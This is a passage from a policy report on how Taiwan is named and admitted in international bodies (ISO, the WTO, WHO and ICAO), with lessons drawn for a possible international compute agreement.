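The label reached the rest of the world mostly through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private association of national standards bodies, based in Geneva. ISO writes technical standards for almost every industry. Its standard ISO 3166-1 gives each country or territory a two-letter, a three-letter and a numeric code, so that computer systems can read each other's data. The Geneva Court of Justice's *ACJC/370/2009* (2009) records Taiwan's codes as TW, TWN and 158, and the PRC's as CN, CHN and 156.

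ISO does not choose the names that go with the codes. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *5A_329/2009* (2010) describes how the 2006 edition worked:

- ISO took country names from a list that the UN Statistics Division publishes for coding statistics.
- For independent countries it also used the UN's terminology lists, which cover UN members, members of the UN's specialized agencies and parties to the statute of the UN's court.
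- Changes of name came mainly from UN headquarters.

A member state that dislikes its entry can ask the UN to change it, as Turkey did in 2022 when it became Türkiye. Taiwan can't do this because it has no UN seat. Chng thinks ISO's wording reflects political pressure. Such pressure may have shaped the wording at the UN, but ISO's own rules are enough to explain why ISO uses it.

Drun and Glaser say the label entered the standard in 1974, while the Taipei Times says 1998, which it treats as the year ISO first published the list. ISO published the first edition in 1974, so the earlier date is more likely.

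The label then spreads by default, because programmers who need a list of countries download ISO's. Public bodies do much the same. In 2018 the Swedish Tax Agency changed its entry from "Republic of China (Taiwan)" to "Taiwan, Province of China". According to Hong Kong Free Press (2018), the agency explained that it follows ISO 3166 and that the old name did not match the Swedish form for country names. Taipei demanded an immediate correction, but the officials saw the change as a technical one. The European Union Agency for Railways also has a database entry for "Taiwan (Province of China)", which cites ISO as its source.

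RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, had a similar dispute with Taipei over how its membership directory named Taiwan. Zora Lin reports in BTW Media, a technology site, that Taiwan's representative complained about the name. RIPE NCC answered that it stays neutral by using ISO's list.

Each of these organizations can say it is only following another. The tax agency and the internet registry cite ISO, ISO cites the UN, and the UN's lawyers cite a resolution that does not mention Taiwan. Beijing cites the resulting listings as evidence of a consensus. Taipei can bargain for a vote or equal treatment in return for accepting a naming formula, but a listing involves no negotiation, so Taipei gets nothing for tolerating the name.

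Beijing does push the label where there is no list to copy. NGOs need accreditation to get into UN meetings, and Drun and Glaser found that Beijing has held up groups whose websites or brochures mention "Taiwan" on its own. Most give in, since Taiwan has little to do with their work. Humanists International is unusually open about having done so. In *A note on UN terminology on this website*, it explains that it changed its pages at the request of the UN committee that handles accreditation, because it values its work at the Human Rights Council. It now writes "Taiwan, Province of China" for the state, but keeps "Taiwanese" as an adjective, leaves names such as National Taiwan University alone and puts a notice on each page it has altered.

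ISO 3166 does help Taipei by giving Taiwan its own codes. A database built on the standard keeps Taiwanese entries separate from Chinese ones, whatever name appears on the screen. A company can display "Taiwan" beside TW and still exchange data with everyone else, which is presumably why the businesses Chng mentions could fix their menus so easily. A chip registry built on the standard would work the same way.

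### The lawsuit against ISO

Taipei asked ISO several times to change the entry, and on 20 July 2007 it sued. ISO is an association under Swiss private law, so Taipei relied on the articles of the Swiss Civil Code that protect a person's name. It asked the court in Geneva to forbid ISO from using "Taiwan, Province of China" and order it to use "Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead. ISO replied that its wording followed UN practice, that Taiwan could not sue because it was not an internationally recognized state, and that the matter was not for a civil court to decide.

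The first court sided with Taipei on the preliminary questions in September 2008 and was ready to hear the case, but the Geneva Court of Justice reversed that decision in March 2009. The judges accepted that Taiwan has the features of a state and that Switzerland deals with it directly on practical matters. But they reasoned that a state's name bears on its identity, and that ISO's standard is so widely used that changing the name would impose the new one on the whole international community. They did not discuss the fact that the existing name is imposed in the same way. They also reasoned that ordering the change would break with Switzerland's one-China policy, which only the federal government may alter.

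Taipei appealed, and on 9 September 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case by three votes to two. It disagreed with the Geneva judges about statehood, holding that a state exists if it has a territory, a population and an effective, independent government, and that recognition by others only confirms this. The court found that Taiwan met this test and could therefore sue in Swiss courts, but stressed that its decision did not amount to diplomatic recognition.

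Taiwan lost because its own claim said it was fighting politically for recognition as an independent democratic state, and accused ISO of taking part in the UN's violation of that aspiration. The court concluded that the case was about recognition, which is a matter for the Swiss government, not civil judges. It never ruled on whether the label was accurate or lawful. A narrower claim, asking ISO only to delete "Province of China", might have looked less like a request for recognition, though the Geneva judges would probably have rejected that too.

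Taiwan Today's *Swiss court backs Taiwan's ISO stance* (2010) reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry welcomed the court's finding that Taiwan qualifies as a country and has the right to sue. But ISO's entry did not change. Yu (2024) quoted "TAIWAN, PROVINCE OF CHINA" from ISO's website in an April message to a RIPE mailing list.

Drun and Glaser want the United States and like-minded countries to press ISO to reverse its decision, a proposal that The Diplomat (2022) repeated when Beijing published its latest white paper. Chng is collecting signatures for the same purpose. Both campaigns are difficult because ISO takes its names from the UN, where Beijing has a seat and Taipei does not. ISO could change its rule, but it would then have to decide what to call every disputed territory, which it would understandably rather avoid. Persuading the bodies that copy the list to display a different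 name looks more promising, although Taipei has to persuade them one at a time.

### The WTO conference in Cameroon, March 2026

In 2026 a listing kept Taiwan out of a WTO meeting it had a right to attend. Cameroon was due to host the fourteenth meeting of the WTO's highest decision-making body, the Ministerial Conference, in Yaoundé from 26 to 29 March. Taiwan, a full member under its customs-territory name, planned to send eighteen people, led by its chief trade negotiator, Yang Jen-ni.

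Most of the detail comes from Taipei's side, above all from the *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026) by Taiwan's WTO mission. The mission says it had been trying unsuccessfully since November 2024 to meet Cameroon's delegation about practical arrangements. On 21 February 2026 Cameroon issued the delegates' approved pre-enrolment, which they needed before travelling, and gave their nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China".

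Taiwan's mission immediately asked to see Cameroon's ambassador, but the two ambassadors did not meet until 5 March, with help from the WTO Secretariat. Taiwan suggested several workarounds that earlier hosts had used, then sent two formal letters and set a deadline of 16 March. When the deadline passed, the WTO's director-general advised waiting until 18 March, and Taiwan waited a day longer. Having heard nothing, it withdrew on the morning of 20 March.

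In its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), Taiwan's WTO mission argued that the label "Taiwan, Province of China" placed Taiwan under the sovereignty of another WTO member, which no full member has to accept. It said a host must give every delegation visas and entry on equal terms and may not put its own diplomatic policy first. It insisted that Cameroon's conduct must not become a precedent, and warned other members that a future host could do the same to them.

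At 7:18 that evening Cameroon's mission emailed a thirty-day visa exemption for the delegates. It was dated 19 March, so Cameroon may have prepared it before Taiwan pulled out. The document misspelled several names. It addressed the head of the mission as "Dr" and the ten men (or the other nine, if he was one of them) as "Ms." Taiwan's mission replied on 23 March that it had received the exemption too late to rearrange the trip and doubted that border officials would honour the exemption.

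The WTO's account is more favorable to Cameroon. A spokesperson told Reuters that after the director-general stepped in, new visas were ready on 20 March "in line with Taiwan's request" (*Taiwan says Cameroon visas for WTO summit riddled with errors*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible. Taiwan's mission complained about the exemption in some detail without mentioning the old label, so Cameroon had probably dropped it by then. If so, Taipei got the label removed but still missed the conference. It was the first ministerial conference Taiwan had declined to attend since 2001, when WTO members approved its entry.

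Cameroon has offered no public explanation in these accounts, and its foreign ministry did not answer Reuters. Chao (2026), in *Taiwan withdraws from WTO event in Cameroon over national designation*, reports that Taipei says it was told the label reflected Cameroon's "foreign policy" and would stay. Taiwan's foreign ministry also said that the United States, Japan and allied countries had supported its appeals to the WTO.

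Only circumstantial evidence suggests that Beijing asked for the label. Beijing has close economic and political ties with African governments and has been working to keep Taiwan out of international bodies. Taiwan's WTO mission accused Cameroon of putting "bilateral policy concerns" above its obligations, presumably meaning Cameroon's relations with Beijing. The mission did not allege in either of its statements that Beijing had made a request.

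On 24 March, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Taipei of using the conference for "political manipulation" in pursuit of independence. According to Africanews, he also tied Taiwan's participation in international organizations to Beijing's one-China position. Lin's remarks show that Beijing approved of the outcome but don't establish that it arranged it.

The label may well have started as a default in visa software. But Taiwan protested immediately and Cameroon left the label in place for almost a month, so by March keeping it was a choice, whoever prompted it. Taiwan's negotiated WTO name did not prevent this, because its delegates needed permission to enter Cameroon and the Cameroonian government filled in that form. A compute agreement that settled Taiwan's name in the treaty text could face the same problem the first time its members met abroad.

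In Taiwan the opposition blamed the government as well as Cameroon. *台灣首度被迫缺席WTO會議* (周, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes an August exchange between Ma Wen-chun, a KMT legislator, and the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung. Lin said Cameroon had got only one delegate's details entirely right. Taiwan's WTO representative had asked for corrections, then judged that they could not arrive in time for the journey. Ma asked why that one delegate had not gone alone. She worried that other hosts would copy Cameroon if an incorrect form was enough to keep Taiwan away.

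Lin largely agreed. He conceded that the handling of the case needed review and said that in future Taiwan should "participate amid protest" rather than only protest, and do what it could to overcome visa and entry problems. Taipei came to the same conclusion at the Asian Development Bank in 1988. If Taiwan keeps to this approach, it will be less likely to miss meetings over a hostile label on a form, but its officials may sometimes have to travel on papers that call their country a Chinese province.

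## Consent: how Beijing grants, routes and withdraws permission

Even where everyone agrees on a name for Taiwan's delegates, Beijing claims the right to decide whether they may attend. The best record of how it uses that right comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which may also be the most favourable case for Taiwan in the UN system. Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, says in Health Policy Watch's *Taiwan the contested bone of global health diplomacy amid pandemic mayhem* that WHO is probably the only UN organization with any contacts in Taiwan.

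The ROC helped found WHO. In 1972 WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, gave China's seat to the PRC in Resolution 25.1, which copied the wording of Resolution 2758. Taipei began asking for an observer's seat in 1997. *Cross-Strait Relations and International Organizations* (Lindemann 2014) lists twelve unsuccessful bids up to 2008. Taipei's allies tried "Republic of China (Taiwan)", then "Taiwan", and in 2003 "health authorities of Taiwan", which implies little about Taiwan's status. The softer names also failed, so the name can't have been Beijing's only objection.

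Beijing's consent mattered a great deal during several emergencies in Taiwan. An earthquake in September 1999 killed more than 2,400 people. Beijing insisted that foreign help go through it first, and a six-member UN relief mission had to wait for its permission, according to Lindemann. When the respiratory disease SARS reached Taiwan in 2003, WHO could not assist the island directly.

### The 2005 memorandum

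On 14 May 2005 China's health ministry and the WHO Secretariat signed a memorandum of understanding on contacts with Taiwan's health experts. Neither has published it. Chen Shui-bian of the DPP, then Taiwan's president, later wrote in an article excerpted by China Digital Times that fear of an avian flu pandemic had pushed Beijing to consent. *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014) describes a more defensive motive. WHO's members were about to finish revising the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting outbreaks, and people saw the memorandum as Beijing's attempt to prevent a direct link between WHO and a reporting office in Taiwan. Beijing may have had both motives.

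American diplomats did much of the negotiating. The memorandum was one of four parts of a package meant to bring Taiwan into the health regulations. The other parts included an agreement to notify Beijing and a letter from WHO to Taipei. Taiwan's foreign ministry complained publicly about the name "Taiwan, China" in the memorandum. According to *Taiwan MOFA Criticises PRC Position at WHA* (2005), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, the institute's deputy director replied that Washington had consulted Taipei fully and that it was hardly surprising for a UN organization and a UN member to use UN terminology.

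Taipei did not have the text of the memorandum. A second leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan Does Not Plan to Release WHO-PRC MOU* (2005), describes American alarm at a rumour that Taiwan's delegation had obtained a copy and might publish it, which could have wrecked the deal. Vice Foreign Minister Michael Kau called from Geneva to say that Taiwan had no copy and would keep the memorandum confidential, though "we hate" the name. He was still trying to get a draft of WHO's letter to Taipei, and threatened to force a vote on observer status if WHO did not produce one.

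Taiwan's elected government could not get the contents of the memorandum. Two weeks after the signing, however, a spokesman for the opposition KMT announced that he had obtained them from Beijing's offices for Taiwan affairs, the Taipei Times reported. He described the memorandum as a special arrangement for as long as the two sides of the Taiwan Strait had no agreement of their own.

Taipei later complained that neither Beijing nor WHO had consulted it. The complaint is fair but incomplete, since Taipei had followed the talks through Washington. A government that negotiates through another government can end up with terms it has never read, and this could easily happen to Taipei with a compute agreement, because Washington and Beijing would probably settle the main points between themselves.

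Within two days, Beijing was using the memorandum to argue against a larger concession. On 16 May China's health minister, Gao Qiang, described it to the assembly's agenda committee as proof of sincerity while opposing a proposal to admit Taiwan as an observer. Thirty-two countries spoke in appreciation of Beijing's flexibility, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan Membership Rejected by World Health Organisation*, a Chinese state news report.

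### How a request travels

The procedure for sending a Taiwanese expert to a WHO technical meeting seems to work like this:

1. Taipei asks for a place at the meeting, or a WHO department decides to invite someone from Taiwan.
2. The department takes the matter to a designated official at WHO headquarters, the focal point for the memorandum.
3. WHO clears the contact with China's mission in Geneva at least five weeks before the meeting.
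4. China's health ministry approves or refuses. Chinese authorities also decide which individuals WHO may contact.
5. An approved expert attends in a personal capacity and must rank below director-general. WHO identifies the expert as coming from "Taiwan, China", or names only a city.

Official accounts confirm only the outline. Gao said publicly that WHO could invite Taiwanese experts and send its own staff to Taiwan, and the KMT's summary included the name "Taiwan, China" and the rule that experts attend individually. The other details come from leaks or from people with inside knowledge of the procedure. The focal point appears in a confidential 2010 WHO memo about the health regulations, so the focal point's role in ordinary meetings is partly an inference. Herington and Lee report the rank limit, the personal-capacity rule and the health ministry's role, drawing on a leaked WHO memo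 about how to implement the memorandum. The five weeks' notice, the choice of individuals and the rule about cities come from a 2006 Lancet article by the British public health professor Martin McKee, as quoted in the Taipei Times. McKee also reported that WHO could not invite Taiwanese citizens to join its expert advisory panels.

The conditions on rank and capacity matter as much as the name. "Director-general" is the title of officials who run departments and agencies in Taiwan, so the limit on rank keeps out many of the people who could make decisions on the spot. An expert who attends in a personal capacity can share knowledge but can't commit a government to anything. That may be tolerable at a vaccine seminar, but in a compute agreement it would mean that nobody attending from Taiwan could promise access to a factory or vouch for export figures.

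American officials seem to have expected a looser arrangement. In the cable of 13 May, AIT's deputy director said the package included an agreement to notify Beijing "without seeking consent". A year later, a WHO official told Taiwanese journalists that in most cases Taiwan first needed Beijing's approval. The two statements may have concerned different parts of the package, since the first was about cooperation under the health regulations and the second was about contacts in general. But a duty to notify may also have turned into a consent requirement once WHO staff had to apply it. Officials who must notify a powerful member five weeks ahead will probably wait for its answer. Any text that gives Beijing notice of dealings with Taipei would need to state whether those dealings go ahead if Beijing objects.

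The accounts also differ on emergencies. The same WHO official said WHO could bypass Beijing and contact Taiwan's authorities if faced with a threat like bird flu or SARS. Gao had said WHO could send experts in an emergency "following a certain procedure", which suggests Beijing would still have a role.

### The health regulations and the memo of 2010

The revised health regulations gave Beijing a chance to apply a treaty to Taiwan on its own authority. In April 2007 it agreed with the WHO Secretariat on how the regulations would work in Taiwan, and in May it declared that they covered all of its territory, including "Taiwan Province". Under the regulations, each country names a national focal point, an office that exchanges information with WHO. China's ambassador in Geneva explained in a January 2008 letter that China's focal point would handle routine matters through existing health channels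 across the Taiwan Strait. In an emergency, Beijing would work with the Secretariat under the 2005 memorandum. WHO circulated the letter as an official document, *Application du Règlement sanitaire international (2005)* (2008).

This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for what Beijing might propose in a compute agreement. Beijing accepted duties for Taiwan that only Taipei's health authorities could perform, then offered to pass the information along. If a compute agreement copied the arrangement, chip counts would also have to go through Beijing, and Taipei would be very unlikely to send Beijing its factories' customer records.

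The routing became more direct after the KMT returned to office in 2008. In January 2009 WHO wrote to Taiwan's health authorities asking them to designate a "Point of Contact in Taipei". Ma Ying-jeou's government presented this as Taiwan's entry into the regulations without needing Beijing's approval. The Taipei Times reported in May 2009 that Ma doubted the 2005 memorandum existed and had told a television interviewer that his administration had no way to find out.

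On 9 May 2011, the DPP legislator Kuan Bi-ling released a confidential WHO memo dated 14 September 2010. The Taipei Times reported that WHO had confirmed it was authentic. An executive in the director-general's office had sent it to explain how staff should apply the regulations to Taiwan. Staff were to write "Taiwan Province of China", list Taiwan's data under China, and avoid any act that might imply a separate status. According to the memo, "certain interactions and communications" with Taipei were permitted under an arrangement that China's mission had conveyed to the director-general, Margaret Chan.

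The memo also barred WHO's technical units from writing to Taipei's contact directly, the Taipei Times reported. Their messages had to go through a WHO contact point, who would consult the focal point for the 2005 memorandum when necessary. So the 2009 direct line was still tied to the older consent procedure.

WHO staff also received answers to give if outsiders asked, including that Taiwan, "as a province of China, cannot be party to the IHR" (International Health Regulations). *Memo says Taiwan not a party to IHR* (Chao, 2011) reports that Taiwan's health department insisted Taiwan had been a participant since 2009, and that some officials called it a party. A WHO spokesperson said, after checking with the lawyers, that "Taiwan, China" was part of the regulations, but declined to explain the apparent contradiction. The two positions can both be true, because Taipei could exchange information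 under the regulations as a participant even though WHO regarded the PRC as the only party.

The leak embarrassed Ma's government, which had promoted the names "Taipei" and "Chinese Taipei" as a success. Chiu (2011), then Taiwan's health minister, protested to Chan that WHO had changed the designation without Taipei's knowledge, but he also thanked her for inviting him to that month's assembly and signed as minister of the health department of "Chinese Taipei". Deputy Foreign Minister Shen Lyu-shun publicly called Beijing's goodwill "limited" and said WHO had written the memo to satisfy China. Although Taipei had a nameplate it could accept, a secretariat's internal instructions could still contain the label Taipei had tried to avoid.

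### Does the procedure work?

Beijing insists that it does. In 2020 foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian called it "a smooth process" and said the memorandum was no secret, since information about it was available online, China Daily reported. The numbers give a less flattering picture:

| Period | Party governing Taiwan | Applications to attend WHO technical activities | Result | Source of the count |
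| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year of the memorandum, to May 2006 | DPP | 32 | 14 approved | Taipei |
| 2011 | KMT | 21 | 8 approved, 9 rejected, 4 unanswered | Press reports cited by Herington and Lee |
| Year to May 2025 | DPP | 11 | All approved, for 12 people | Beijing |
| Year to May 2026 | DPP | Not stated | 18 experts approved | Beijing |

Herington and Lee report that Taiwanese representatives attended only 21 of about a thousand WHO technical meetings between 2005 and 2008. Beijing approved all 11 applications it counted in the year to May 2025, but that count may include only requests that reached Beijing, or Taipei may have stopped applying for meetings it expected to be kept out of. The statement for 2026 does not give the number of applications, so it does not show whether Beijing refused anyone.

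The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, has complained about the arrangements since 2005. In April 2026 its council reaffirmed the *WMA Resolution in support of Taiwan's participation in all WHO Health Programs* (2005). The resolution, amended in 2021, describes Taiwan's access to technical meetings as very limited even in the years when Taiwan attended the assembly. It adds that WHO's online portal for the health regulations omits Taiwan's contact point, which slows the exchange of information. The association's open letter of the same month, *Call for the Meaningful Participation of Taiwan in the World Health Assembly* (2026), told WHO's director-general that there must be "no blind spots" on the global health map.

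Beijing's claim is more convincing for the information Taiwan sends than for the information it receives. In a proposal to invite Taiwan, Belize's Ministry of Health & Wellness (2024) pointed out that Taiwan had notified others of avian flu cases in 2013 and 2017, and that in December 2019 it had sent WHO one of the first alerts about the disease later named COVID-19. Belize was arguing for Taiwan's inclusion, but its examples also show that Taiwan can send out urgent information under the present arrangement. Whether WHO makes good use of that information is a separate dispute, in which Taipei accused WHO of ignoring early warnings that the virus spread between people.

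One-way reporting would be of limited use for verifying chip production. The other governments could receive figures from Taipei, but they would also need to ask follow-up questions and get replies from people with authority to answer. A procedure that requires five weeks' notice and lets Beijing choose the experts would be poorly suited to that.

### Eight invitations and ten refusals

On 31 December 2008 President Hu Jintao offered to discuss Taiwan's participation in international organizations. He said the two sides could reach fair and reasonable arrangements through practical consultation, provided that the result did not create "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan". The 1993 white paper had already set that condition, but Beijing was now willing to talk to Taipei, whereas in 2005 it had dealt with WHO and Washington. Talks were possible because Ma's government accepted the 1992 Consensus.

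On 28 April 2009, WHO faxed an invitation to "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to send observers to its assembly the next month, although Taiwan's allies had not submitted a bid that year. Taiwan's health minister led the delegation. Under the 2005 memorandum, WHO had agreed not to invite anyone from Taiwan at the rank of director-general or above, so Beijing had evidently waived its own rank limit once it was satisfied with the political situation. Taiwan's delegates could speak in debates and attend side meetings, but could not vote.

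Taipei's officials said they had arranged this directly with WHO, but later statements by WHO's legal counsel, Steven Solomon, make that hard to believe. *Swelling Bloc Of WHO Member States Proposes Invitation To Taiwan* (Fletcher, 2020) reports Solomon as saying that the director-general invites Taiwan only when it is clear that all member states support doing so. He said that a diplomatically agreeable solution had secured that support from 2009 to 2016.

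In *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, the legal scholar Chen (2020) disagrees, arguing that the assembly's rules and past practice leave the director-general free to invite Taiwan. The argument from practice is the stronger one. Rule 3 lets the director-general invite states that have applied for membership or signed WHO's constitution without accepting it, and territories for which someone has applied for associate membership. Taiwan doesn't fit these categories easily, but neither does the Red Cross, which WHO invites every year. Lindemann explains that such regular observers attend by custom, since WHO's constitution doesn't mention observers, and that directors-general have made sure members consent before inviting them. So although no written rule gives Beijing a veto, the custom of seeking members' consent has much the same effect.

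Taiwan's last invitation to the World Health Assembly arrived in May 2016, days before Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP took office. It was the first to mention the one-China principle, according to the Taipei Times. The assembly opened after Tsai's inauguration, so a DPP minister attended that year. Tsai would not accept that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China, and Taiwan received no invitation in 2017.

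Chan, who had invited Taiwan eight times, was still director-general when the invitations stopped at the 2017 assembly. It is therefore unlikely that her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was behind the first refusal, though some people suspected that he had stopped the invitations in return for Beijing's support. A WHO director said Taiwan was not invited because there was no "cross-strait understanding". Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected this account in *Republic of China (Taiwan) rejects WHO characterization of its participation* and accused WHO of giving in to political pressure from one member.

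Taiwan's allies now propose every year that the World Health Assembly invite Taiwan, and the proposal fails. On 11 May 2026, a week before the assembly opened, Beijing announced that it would not approve Taiwan's participation (Zhou, 2026, *Taiwan's participation in WHA stopped*). On 18 May the assembly held what diplomats call a "two-on-two debate", a format that Taipei and Washington were already discussing in 2005. Palau and Paraguay spoke for Taiwan, and China and Pakistan spoke against (Focus Taiwan, *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*). China's delegate ruled out Taiwan's participation "in any form" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly*). The assembly then left the proposal off its agenda for the tenth year in a row.

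Beijing gave its reason the same evening. It said the "political foundation" for Taiwan to take part "no longer exists" because of the DPP's "persistent separatist stance" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 79th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal*, 2026). It had used the same words a year earlier (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the 78th WHA's Rejection of the Proposal*, 2025). In both statements, it added that Taiwan has no right to participate unless the central government approves.

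### How much the governing party matters

Since 2009, Beijing has generally consented to Taiwan's attendance at the assembly when the KMT governed Taiwan and refused when the DPP did, apart from the overlap in 2016. Herington and Lee think Beijing would probably not have agreed to Taiwan's attendance without the change of government in 2008.

But the KMT also held the presidency when Taiwan's first bids failed in the late 1990s. President Lee Teng-hui was then moving away from Beijing's idea of one China, and in 1999 he called cross-strait ties "special state-to-state" relations. Beijing therefore seems to care about what Taiwan's government says about one China, and the party in office is a good but imperfect guide to that.

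The 2005 memorandum does not fit the simple version either. Beijing agreed to it while the DPP governed, under a president Beijing regarded as a stubborn advocate of independence. Fear of a pandemic, pressure from Washington and the coming revision of the health regulations explain the timing better than a wish to do the KMT a favour. The KMT's chairman, Lien Chan, had met Hu in Beijing about two weeks before the signing, but the American cables describe many months of negotiation, which must have begun well before his visit. The KMT's early access to the contents does suggest that Beijing wanted its friends in Taiwan to get some credit.

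The approval rate for technical meetings changed little when the governing party changed. Under Beijing's procedure, 14 of 32 requests succeeded in the first year, when the DPP governed, and 8 of 21 in 2011, when the KMT did. These are small samples from different sources, and the meetings may not have been comparable. Still, if the KMT's return to power had opened technical meetings to Taiwan as it opened the assembly, the 2011 rate should have been much higher. Since 2016, technical meetings have stayed open to a few people from Taiwan each year.

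Taiwan's entry into the WTO supports the same conclusion. Taiwan joined in January 2002, under the same DPP president. Long before he took office, the governments involved had agreed on the order in which China and Taiwan would join and the name Taiwan would use, and Beijing did not undo that agreement when he won.

Beijing seems to set different conditions for two kinds of participation. For ministers to attend publicly, it wants a government in Taipei that accepts some version of one China. It will let individual experts work quietly under any government in Taipei, as long as it controls the name they appear under, their rank and who is chosen. If a compute agreement followed this pattern, Beijing might accept Taiwanese engineers in a technical group even with the DPP in power, but refuse Taipei a seat where governments make decisions. This is an inference from one organization, and health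 may be an unusually easy case because governments find it embarrassing to obstruct work against disease.

### What lapses and what survives

When the DPP returned to office in 2016, Taiwan's arrangements with international bodies did not all suffer equally:

| Arrangement | What it rests on | After 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observer at the World Health Assembly | A new invitation each year | Ended in 2017 |
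| WHO technical meetings | Approval of each expert | Continued on a small scale |
| Contact point for the health regulations | WHO's letter of January 2009 | Continued, though absent from WHO's portal |
| Member of the Asian Development Bank, the WTO and the World Organisation for Animal Health | The body's founding rules or terms of entry | Continued |

Taiwan lost its observer status at WHO when Beijing let the invitation lapse. WHO did not need to vote or give a legal reason, and Taiwan's allies then had to persuade the other members to restore it. To end a membership, Beijing itself has to persuade the other members, as it found at the Asian Development Bank, and Taiwan keeps its seat in the meantime. The DPP has governed for about two-thirds of the time since 2000, and in those years Beijing has not removed Taiwan from the bank or the WTO.

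WHO offers Taiwan no realistic way to get this kind of security. Its constitution opens membership to "all States" and requires only a simple majority vote to admit them, but most members accept that Taiwan is part of China or at least will not vote as if it were a separate state. A territory can become an associate member only if the government responsible for it applies. *Legal Status of Taiwan in the World Health Organization* points out that this government would be Beijing, and that Taipei would have to accept being a territory of China.

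A compute agreement could create a more suitable category in its founding text, as the WTO did with separate customs territories. If that text gave Taipei a permanent place, with its own contact point and reporting duties, none of these would need renewal after each Taiwanese election. Beijing knows this from experience, so it would probably push for annual invitations or an unpublished side letter with the secretariat. Beijing's consent would matter most before it joined, when it could still refuse to sign. After that, a permanent place would protect Taiwan's status better than it would protect Taiwan's attendance at meetings, which would still depend on host countries such as Cameroon.

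## Pressure on the secretariats of international organizations

Even with a permanent place in an agreement, Taipei would depend on the agreement's secretariat. Secretariats draw up guest lists, accredit delegates and journalists, edit documents and decide when to ask for legal advice. Members seldom vote on these decisions, so a government that wants to keep Taiwan out may need to persuade only a few officials.

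Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Beijing and other governments test that rule. *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations* (Lam and Fung, 2021) notes that most research on informal influence over international organizations concerns the United States and other powerful democracies.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, sets safety standards for air travel. Its members meet in an assembly every three years. Taiwan is a sizeable gap in ICAO's coverage. In 2024, 90 airlines flew between Taiwan and 117 cities, according to a letter to ICAO from members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025).

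Taiwan attended ICAO's 2013 assembly as a guest of Roberto Kobeh, then president of the organization's Council, and its delegates could not vote. The invitation went to an aviation agency, the "Chinese Taipei Civil Aeronautics Administration", rather than to a government (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to Taiwan's presence at the 38th Session*, 2013). It arrived two weeks before the meeting, after what the state newspaper China Daily (2016) calls "an exchange of views" with the mainland. VOA reports that ICAO officials later said they had invited Taiwan only because China asked them to.

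ICAO at first rejected every Taiwanese journalist who applied to cover its 2013 assembly. It reversed that decision after Beijing asked it to invite Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news agency report cited in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly* (2016).

By the next assembly, in September 2016, the DPP governed Taiwan. In August, Taipei's Mainland Affairs Council approached Beijing about the meeting and was "flatly rejected", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Taiwan Excluded From U.N. Meeting Over ‘One China’*. ICAO did not invite Taiwan. Its spokesman, Anthony Philbin, said that the agency followed the UN's one-China policy and that "arrangements had been made" in 2013 but not this time.

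Beijing gave two reasons for Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO, according to Gulf Times' *Angry Taiwan blames China for ICAO exclusion*. Foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that only sovereign countries could take part, and that the earlier arrangements had rested on a "consensus" between Beijing and Taipei. The first reason can't explain the change, because Beijing did not consider Taiwan sovereign in 2013 either.

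ICAO also turned away two journalists that September. It refused Chia Chang of the United Daily News because it would not accept a Taiwanese passport. Yuli Hu of Taiwan's Central News Agency had a Canadian passport, but an official said ICAO could not accredit anyone from a Taiwanese outlet. Both refusals were consistent with the UN lawyers' old advice on passports and the Central News Agency. But ICAO had admitted Taiwanese reporters in 2013, when the advice was the same.

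Many American critics blame ICAO's secretary general at the time, Fang Liu, who is Chinese. *Taiwan's Wings Clipped*, a 2016 Washington Examiner opinion piece, calls her nationality "no coincidence", and the House letter says cooperation with Taiwan shrank severely under her. Liu may well have made things worse. In 2020, while she was in office, ICAO blocked social media users who asked about Taiwan's exclusion, according to a US State Department account quoted in *The U.S. Is Right to Support Taiwan's Participation in International Organizations* (Schaefer, 2024). But she can't be the main reason for Taiwan's absence, because it continued after she left.

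ICAO's latest assembly met in Montreal from 23 September to 3 October 2025, when Juan Carlos Salazar was secretary general. Taipei again asked to attend as a guest and planned to send a team to the city whether or not ICAO invited it, the Taipei Times reported. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the assembly that ICAO's technical work should include Taiwan, and China's delegate, Liang Nan, objected. High-level officials from ten of Taiwan's diplomatic allies also called for its inclusion, but Taiwan did not take part. The Council president's opening speech, recorded in ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026), welcomed industry bodies, non-governmental organizations and "many other entities", so the assembly was evidently open to guests that were not states.

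Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO suggests that its importance to chipmaking would not guarantee it a seat in a compute agreement. Taiwan matters to aviation too, but most governments have tolerated its absence from ICAO because flights have continued anyway. Its absence from a compute agreement would be harder to tolerate, because the agreement would need Taipei's help.

### Objections and unpublished agreements

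Beijing's responsibility is easy to establish when its diplomats object in front of other members. In 2020 and 2021, for example, they openly blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency, and complained about the foundation's Taiwanese chapter. Börjesson and Chen's volume mentions the case.

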